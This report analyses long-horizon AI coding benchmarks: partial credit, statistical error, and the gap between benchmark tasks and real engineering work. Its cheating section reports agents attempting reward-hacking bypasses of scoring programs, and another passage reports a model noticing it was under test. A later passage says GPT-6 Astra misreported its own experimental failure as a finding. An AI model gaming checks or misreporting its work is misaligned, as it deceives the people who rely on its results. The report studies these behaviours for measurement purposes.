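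Tasks about performance add a speed threshold. In one, the agent writes a graphics chip routine used by AlphaFold 3, a program that predicts protein structures. The routine first has to give correct results in 20 cases. The scoring program then times it on inputs of 10 sizes, and the median time for each size must be at most 10.4 milliseconds. A routine that takes 10.5 milliseconds fails just like one that takes 50. The threshold only makes sense on the type of chip used to set it.

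None of these methods can establish whether a person could use the finished product, so SWE-Marathon has an AI agent try out its product clones in a browser. The agent records what happens when it signs up, finds a channel or writes a message, and a separate judge scores each item on a list. One Slack clone passed every test of its server, but new users could not get past the registration window. An engineer would have noticed this within seconds, but the tests missed it because they sent requests straight to the server.

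### Partial credit

In one SWE-Marathon run, an agent building a C compiler stopped with 778 of 780 visible tests passing and scored zero, the same as if it had written nothing. All-or-nothing grading is reasonable for a compiler, since a customer wants one that works, but it discards most of the information from an expensive run.

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li et al., 2026) compared strict marking with partial credit on 46 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The tasks include software engineering, games and work with climate data. Runs are limited to 90 minutes, much shorter than MirrorCode's, but they used 9.8 million tokens and cost $11 on average.

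The score for a task is a weighted average over its parts, as in RoadmapBench, but here a part can also earn partial credit, for example when an agent approximately reproduces a published figure. If a task has five equally weighted parts, and the agent completes four and earns 0.7 on the fifth, its score is 4.7/5, or 0.94. That score passes if the pass mark is 0.9 but fails if the mark is 0.95 or 1.

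| Pass mark | Grok 4.5, the best model | Average of 17 models |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19.6% (9 tasks) | 3.2% |
| 0.95 | 28.3% (13 tasks) | 6.4% |

Ten of the 17 models never reached the strict pass mark of 0.95, so strict marking could not rank them against one another. Across all 782 runs, 50 reached 0.95, 241 scored below 0.05, and the remaining 491 (62.8%) earned only partial credit, including 90 that scored 0.75 or more. Kimi K2.6, one of the ten, had five runs above 0.75, the best at 0.94.

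Li and colleagues argue that ranking models on tasks this hard requires partial credit. Partial credit does separate models that make some progress from those that make none. But the models that each solved one task at the 0.95 threshold had average scores between 0.27 and 0.32, and with one run at each of 46 tasks, chance could easily produce a gap that small.

The low solve rates are also partly due to the benchmark's design. The benchmark makers ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on the tasks for 90 minutes and adjusted them until they were challenging but still solvable in principle. In the full test, 79% of the unsuccessful runs they classified were still going when time ran out. These runs scored between 0.10 and 0.35 on average, depending on the model, so most needed much more than a few extra minutes. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that agents cannot sustain long work, but without longer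 runs, nobody can tell whether an agent is incapable or just slow. The time limit also seems to have varied, since the model Hy3 averaged 176 minutes per task.

Of the runs that agents chose to end early, 14 had already scored at least 0.75. On one legal task, seven models stopped at scores between 0.80 and 0.87 with about 20 minutes left. Strict marking would have grouped these runs with ones that never got started, although the remedy is different. These agents needed another round of checking rather than more skill or time.

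Partial credit also has drawbacks. Somebody has to choose the weights, and a payments service that is nine-tenths complete may be useless to a shop. Partial credit can also make a benchmark look nearly solved. Failed MirrorCode runs typically pass at least 90% of the tests, so most models would score near the top if the score were the share of tests passed. According to figures Clark quotes, lowering the pass mark to just 99% would raise the number of programs rebuilt from 17 to 21.

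Reporting both the strict solve rate and the average score avoids most of these problems. The strict rate shows how often a user would get a finished product, and the average shows progress before the first complete success.

### Cheating and how often it works

Agents sometimes look for a way to get a passing score without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Long runs give them more time to find one, and long tasks have complicated scoring programs with more places to attack. In SWE-Marathon, attempts to cheat used only 5% to 45% of the tokens that honest runs used on the same tasks.

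Desai and colleagues had an AI judge review all 1,300 runs and give each a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.3 or more meant the agent had at least begun to attempt a bypass, and a score of 0.85 or more meant its submitted work contained a deliberate one.

| Outcome | Runs | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent attempted a bypass | 179 | 13.8% |
| It submitted work containing one | 132 | 10.2% |
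| It passed as a result | 0 | 0% |

The scoring program rejected every bypass that the judge found, but the judge could have missed some. An agent that cheated without leaving a trace in its log or files would count as honest, so the true rates of cheating may be higher.

Cheating rates differ widely between models. GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22%, compared with 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. Cheating rates also depend on the scaffold. Cheating accounted for 57% of GPT-5.5's classified failures with Terminus 2 but 24% with Codex.

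According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents had cheated in at least 16% of the apparently successful runs on tasks that take people over eight hours. If an agent seemed to pass half of these tasks but had cheated in 16% of those passes, its real solve rate would be 42%. The 13.8% in SWE-Marathon is instead a share of all runs, nearly all of which failed.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a summary of METR's work, concludes from the 16% that cheating inflates METR's time horizons for long tasks, but only cheating that METR missed could do this, because METR's standard method counts detected cheating as failure. Even a few mistaken passes could still matter, because the long tasks determine a strong model's horizon.

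The extreme case is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) tested before its release. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same scaffold, and the estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how it counted those runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
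| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Counting the runs as failures may understate the model's ability, since an agent that takes a shortcut might have been able to do the work without it. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes gives credit for work the agent didn't do. METR judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, which makes the 270-hour figure hard to believe.

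Before release, Desai and colleagues instructed AI agents to look for ways to pass each task without doing it, and closed 12 loopholes the agents found. Their scoring programs also check for tampering with the tests or tools, and keep the hidden tests and expected outputs out of reach until the run is over. Six of the 20 tasks run without internet access, which stops agents from looking up answers online. This would not have been enough alone, because every cheating attempt the judge found took place on the agent's own machine.

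MirrorCode relies more on its design to prevent cheating, with a separate machine that scores the work by comparing only outputs. Epoch AI also told agents to cheat, and none succeeded against the current version.

Many other benchmarks are easier to exploit. Desai and colleagues cite Terminal Wrench, which found that the scoring programs for over 15% of the tasks in five benchmarks were open to cheating. They also cite SpecBench, where the gap between agents' results on visible and hidden tests widened as programs got larger. If that pattern holds, a passing score on a long task needs more scrutiny than one on a short bug fix.

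### Why twenty tasks give a rough score

Long tasks are expensive to write and run, so benchmarks contain few of them. A single SWE-Marathon run can cost hundreds of dollars, and a full test of the benchmark can cost tens of thousands. An entry on the MirrorCode leaderboard takes 90 runs, which would cost about $22,600 in total if each cost as much as the gotree run.

Suppose an agent attempts 20 tasks five times each and passes 26 of the 100 runs. If all the runs are independent, the standard error of its score is

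√(0.26 × 0.74 / 100) ≈ 4.4 percentage points.

Desai and colleagues calculate their error bars this way, although runs at the same task tend to end alike. If all five runs at a task always ended the same way, the last four would add nothing, and the sample would really be 20:

√(0.26 × 0.74 / 20) ≈ 9.8 percentage points.

The general formula for *T* tasks with *k* runs each is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / (Tk)),

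where *p* is the solve rate and ρ is the correlation between runs at the same task, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always the same). Nguyen and Fithian's finding that repeated runs at METR's tasks disagreed 17% of the time, not the 40% that human time alone would predict, implies a ρ of roughly 1 − 17/40, or about 0.6. With this value, the standard error for the example is 8.1 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 42%.

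| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error if ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 9.8 points |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 8.1 points |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 7.8 points |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.4 points |

Repeating the same tasks barely reduces the error, while spreading the same 100 runs over 100 tasks nearly halves it. But writing another 80 tasks of this size would cost far more than running them.

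These errors apply to estimates of how an agent would do on other tasks of the same kind, which is what most people care about. Running these 20 tasks repeatedly can show precisely how well an agent does on them alone. Comparisons between two agents on the same tasks are also somewhat more reliable than each agent's own error suggests, because a hard task tends to lower both scores.

The same problem affects the other benchmarks. Claude Fable 5's 64% on the MirrorCode leaderboard comes from 90 runs on 15 programs, so its standard error is about 5 points if all the runs are independent and about 12 if runs on the same program always have the same result. On Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, Grok 4.5's 28.3% has a standard error of 6.6 points. Its six-task lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is suggestive but not conclusive.

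Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take a person 16 hours or more, according to Metavert. Passing one more of those five raises a model's solve rate at that length by 20 percentage points.

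## How benchmark tasks differ from real software work

By November 2026 the best AI systems could finish benchmark tasks that take a person about a working week. They can only sometimes do a week of an engineer's work, mainly when the instructions are exact and a computer can check the result. They fail more often on tests that are closer to an ordinary job, though their scores on those tests are also rising fast.

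### What the inference assumes

Anyone who uses benchmark results to predict performance on real software work has to assume that the tasks are typical of what engineers do and that the instructions are about as vague as real requests. They also have to assume that a team would accept code that passes the tests, and that a week of work on the benchmark is equivalent to a week on the job.

A week of benchmark work probably differs from a week of ordinary work, because METR times people who are new to the code. On METR's own issues, its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, so a benchmark week could be a day's work or less for someone who knows the project. The ratio may be smaller for most of METR's tasks, which METR designs to need little background knowledge, but much ordinary work does need it.

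In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calls METR's tasks contrived and points to five differences from real work that Kwa and colleagues had listed themselves. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

| METR's first suite | An example from ordinary work |
|---|---|
| A program can score every result | Two designs both work, and the team has to choose one |
| No other agents are involved | Another team has to approve the change |
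| Resources are rarely scarce | The new feature must not raise the hosting bill |
| A single mistake seldom ruins the task | A faulty update deletes customers' data |
| Nothing changes unless the agent changes it | Colleagues edit the same files during the week |

Kwa and colleagues also rated their tasks for messiness, using 16 factors of this kind. Models did worse on messier tasks. None passed more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin argues that METR should have made this its main result. However, the models tested date from early 2025 or before, and Kwa and colleagues found that success rates had risen at a similar pace on messy and tidy tasks.

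One reader replied to Witkin that such criticism is most useful when it includes a testable prediction of how far the results will carry over to other work. Several groups ran such tests in 2026.

### Whether maintainers would accept the code

For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR asked four active maintainers of open-source projects to judge AI patches ("PRs" are pull requests). The maintainers work on scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest, which supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests, and the other 31 served as a side check.

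The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave a reason. METR didn't tell them who had written the patches, and it included 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those. Since reviewers disagree this much about good code, METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%.

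On average, the models' test scores were 34.9 percentage points higher than their acceptance rates, or 24.2 points higher after the adjustment. Those two gaps imply the following averages:

| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The patch passes the tests | About 58% |
| A maintainer would merge it | About 23% |
| A maintainer would merge it, adjusted | About 33% |

The maintainers would merge about four in ten of the AI patches that pass the tests, compared with nearly seven in ten of the human patches. If success is measured by the maintainers' decisions instead of the tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon on these tasks falls from about 50 minutes to about 8.

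Some rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project or didn't fix the reported problem at all. Claude Opus 4 passed clearly more tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches, because most of the additional patches that passed had poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality. A benchmark that counts only tests would therefore have shown a much larger gain for Opus 4 than for Sonnet 4.5, even though maintainers would have noticed more improvement with Sonnet 4.5.

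METR does not conclude that the models could not write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and revises. METR expects better instructions to solve many of the quality problems. The review also differed from normal practice in ways that could help or hurt the agents. The maintainers had to work without their usual automatic checks, but METR asked them to overlook the absence of tests that a project would normally require.

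METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. Its side check found this wrong for only one of 27 issues, but OpenAI's audits found many more tests that reject correct work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers write the tests in a pull request to check one specific change, not to define what any valid solution must do. Where a test is too strict, the AI's score is too low, so the true gap may be somewhat smaller than METR's figure.

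The study is a better guide to the models of 2025 than to those of late 2026. Its reference solutions also changed only about 17 lines on average. The gap between test scores and acceptance could well be wider on week-long tasks, because reviewers have far more code to object to and agents' code tends to become worse organised as they extend it. METR found weak signs that acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year. The difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted only the models that led at their release.

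An earlier METR experiment is consistent with the result. In early 2025, when the leading models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified, METR found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI. Patches that pass the tests but need repair would help explain the slowdown.

Cognition tried to build maintainers' standards into FrontierCode, a benchmark it released in June 2026. Maintainers built the tasks for their own projects. On FrontierCode's second version, Claude Opus 5.5 gets about half the score Anthropic reports for it on SWE-bench Pro. The two benchmarks differ in both tasks and grading, so the gap can't be attributed to the maintainers' standards alone. Cognition also sells a coding agent, so it competes with some of the companies whose models it tests.

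### Vaguer instructions

Snorkel AI released Senior SWE-Bench in July 2026, with help from researchers at Princeton and the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Its 100 tasks come from 12 repositories and date from February 2026 or later, which is after the training cutoffs of most of the models tested. Each task is based on work by someone who had already made hundreds of changes to the project, and some tasks combine several pull requests. Agents receive a bug report or feature request written as a colleague might post it in a chat channel. Half of the tasks are private.

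In one task, the agent has to add support for tasks with several steps to Harbor, a program for running AI benchmarks that could previously give only one instruction per task. The programmer who originally made this change had to decide where each step's files should go, how to combine the scores, and what to do when a step produced no score. He stored the steps in a folder called `steps`, but `phases` would have worked as well.

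A test written in advance would have to look for one of those names, which is why benchmarks like SWE-bench Pro spell out so many details. Snorkel AI instead creates some of the tests after the agent has finished:

1. An expert writes a recipe for what to check, for example that the steps run in order and their scores add up correctly. The recipe doesn't fix the design.
2. A second AI agent reads the submitted code and writes tests that follow the recipe and fit the design.
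3. An AI judge reviews these tests and can ask for corrections or discard the trial.
4. The finished tests run like any others, with no AI involved.

The tests may cover behaviour that isn't in the request, but only if a senior engineer would expect it. An agent can fail for building a new login system when the project already has one, or for sending 20 million records in a single reply. Another AI judge compares the code's quality with that of the rest of the project and grades it from A to F, and any grade above a D is good enough.

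Claude Fable 5 led with 29.1%. On about half of the tasks, no agent met the full standard, although at least one agent passed the basic behaviour checks on most of those. Snorkel AI also wrote a guided version of each task, with much more information about how to solve it, and agents solved all but about five of the 100. The agents therefore had the technical ability to solve most of the tasks, but lacked the ability to work out what a good solution required.

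The benchmark may be harder than real work in one way, since an engineer can ask what a vague request means. Its AI judges can also make mistakes, though Snorkel AI checks that the human solution passes repeatedly and that an empty one fails. The company sells data and evaluation services to AI developers, so it gains from showing that existing tests are too easy. But Kim and colleagues also found evidence that they are too easy when they experimented with shorter, more casual requests.

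Snorkel AI found that Claude Fable 5 showed signs of recognising that it was in a benchmark about three times as often as Claude Opus 4.8. If a model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test, its score is a less reliable guide to how it will behave for a customer.

### Work on private company code

Most benchmarks use open-source projects, which are often tools for other programmers, while company engineers work on products with their own customers and rules. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes ten tasks in private code that the lab licensed from companies, including code for an events app with over 200,000 users and a finance service that has processed over 100,000 bank statements.

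In one task, a billing service is sending invoices without tax and must be fixed by Monday. The instructions are one paragraph long and don't name the file or function to change. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some use an outside service that calculates tax from the buyer's address, and some charge none. Certain customers are exempt regardless of how the business handles tax.

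The agent has to find out from the code how the platform records all this. It must also choose between the tax service's test system and its live one, according to the type of account. If the service rejects an address, the program must report the problem but still send the invoice. Once the customer has paid, it must file the sale with the tax service under the right invoice number. The calculation itself is simple, and most of the difficulty lies in finding the rules and applying them in every part of the program they affect.

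Specific Labs ran eight combinations of model and scaffold eight times on each of ten tasks, 640 runs in all. Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code had the highest solve rate, 38.8%, followed by GPT-6 Astra in Codex with 33.8%, a difference of four runs out of 80. Given the small number of tasks and the correlation between repeated runs that Nguyen and Fithian's data imply, the leading combination's solve rate on similar tasks could be anywhere from about 15% to 63%.

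The business rules and outside services may account for more of the difficulty than vague wording or private code, or Specific Labs may have chosen hard tasks. Vague wording alone probably doesn't explain the low scores, because Specific Labs considers its instructions about as specific as those of DeepSWE, where some models have done far better. Private code alone doesn't seem to be enough either, since Muse Spark 1.1 scored only ten points lower on the private set of SWE-bench Pro than on the public one. Specific Labs presumably benefits if AI developers decide they need private code, and ten tasks cannot represent what companies do in general.

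### Work that calls for judgement

Engineers also make decisions that no test can settle, such as which feature to build or whether an odd result matters. For their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues gave AI models some tasks of this kind from AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, describes two of them.

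In one experiment, models designed new tests for AI systems, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Neither task is ordinary software work, and the researchers have their own ideas about what makes a good test design. Still, engineers regularly have to decide what to test and how to recognise a good answer.

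METR's results also show progress. A year earlier, the models' test designs were "clearly below the bar" METR had set. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar", though evidently not yet useful to METR. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish because the tasks have no automatic score.

The same lack of a score may explain why AI lags here. Developers improve models by letting them attempt huge numbers of tasks and rewarding success, which is much easier when a computer can recognise success. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where this is possible, and warns that progress may not have sped up as much in other work. METR (2026) considers Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but unlikely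 to be able to fully automate AI research. METR gave this assessment in a summary that Anthropic could review and edit before publication.

Epoch AI tried a more direct test in October, when it gave six models 11 tasks from its own employees' work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the standards that apply to a human employee. However, Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every result.

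The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work. In a trial experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models instead of a fault in its own experiment. The program ran without crashing, so an ordinary software test might have passed it.

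Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the employee standard, including the two in the title, which lead Epoch AI's general index of AI ability. Epoch AI is a small research organisation and much of its work isn't programming, so the result applies only loosely to software companies. But it shows that a model can lead on benchmarks and still need someone to check and correct its work.

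These scores can also hide progress. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the October test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that AI has mastered, the remaining tasks will always look difficult, even as AI improves.

### Agents at work inside OpenAI

AI companies can compare benchmark results with the jobs their own staff give to agents. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", by which it meant a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

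OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) found that agents performed worse on tasks assigned by OpenAI employees than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original suite. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They passed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model.

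The two reports are compatible, because an agent that can do some multi-day jobs may still fail half of the jobs that take an afternoon. The November figures are more useful for deciding whether to delegate a job, since they include a failure rate.

The 46% score on OpenAI's jobs of two to four hours seems low given METR's finding that leading models can finish week-long tasks. This may be partly because the two results are based on different people's working time. If OpenAI's hours are for its own researchers, an outsider taking 5 to 18 times as long, the ratio METR found, would need 10 to 72 hours, a range that includes a working week. The ratio comes from a small experiment on METR's own code, so this calculation shows only that the two results could agree.

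Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the disagreement is real and growing. Naam calculates that, for an 80% chance of success, estimates based on METR's data give task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figures and 41 times as long as Google's. Familiarity with the code could explain a factor of 5 to 18, leaving a factor of roughly 2 to 8. The remainder might come from the messiness of real work or from Naam's method, which infers METR time horizons from scores on Epoch AI's general index instead of using measured ones.

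OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily even though the agents often fail. Udinmwen reports that some researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on them. An agent that fails half the time can still be worth using if someone can spot the failures quickly, so benchmarks may also understate how useful agents are.

### Evidence that the gap is closing

Some real jobs closely resemble benchmark tasks. A company that moves an old program to a new language already has a working original to compare with, much as in MirrorCode. Cotra points out that by early 2026 agents had written a web browser and a C compiler and moved a giant game to another platform, projects that would each have taken people weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than the agents' measured time horizons suggested. For work with such exact specifications, results on long benchmark tasks may be a fair guide to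 what agents can do, or even an underestimate.

Scores on the more realistic tests are rising too. On Real-SWE, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 16.2% of runs and the later GPT-6 Astra in 33.8%, both in the Codex scaffold. With ten tasks, the exact gain is uncertain, but it shows that models can improve on work that involves private code and business rules.

The largest gain is on the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents freelance projects that professionals have already been paid to complete. An agent's score is the percentage of projects on which its work is judged at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra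 each scored about 21%.

Anthropic was reporting on its own model, but a rise from 2.5% to 41.3% on the index in 13 months is too large to dismiss as the result of a favourable setup. It also weakens the view that AI improves only where a computer can mark the answers. According to a reader's comment on Hong and colleagues' article, the index has 240 projects in 23 fields, and 45.6% of the early failures were due to work below a professional standard. Because the index covers far more than code, the 41.3% doesn't measure the share of software jobs that AI can do.

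Claude Fable 5.2 can therefore match a professional on about two in five freelance projects and still fall short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee. This may be because a freelance project comes with a brief and the files it needs, and ends when the client has the result. Employees have to gather much of that context themselves, and Epoch AI designed its tasks to require agents to do the same.
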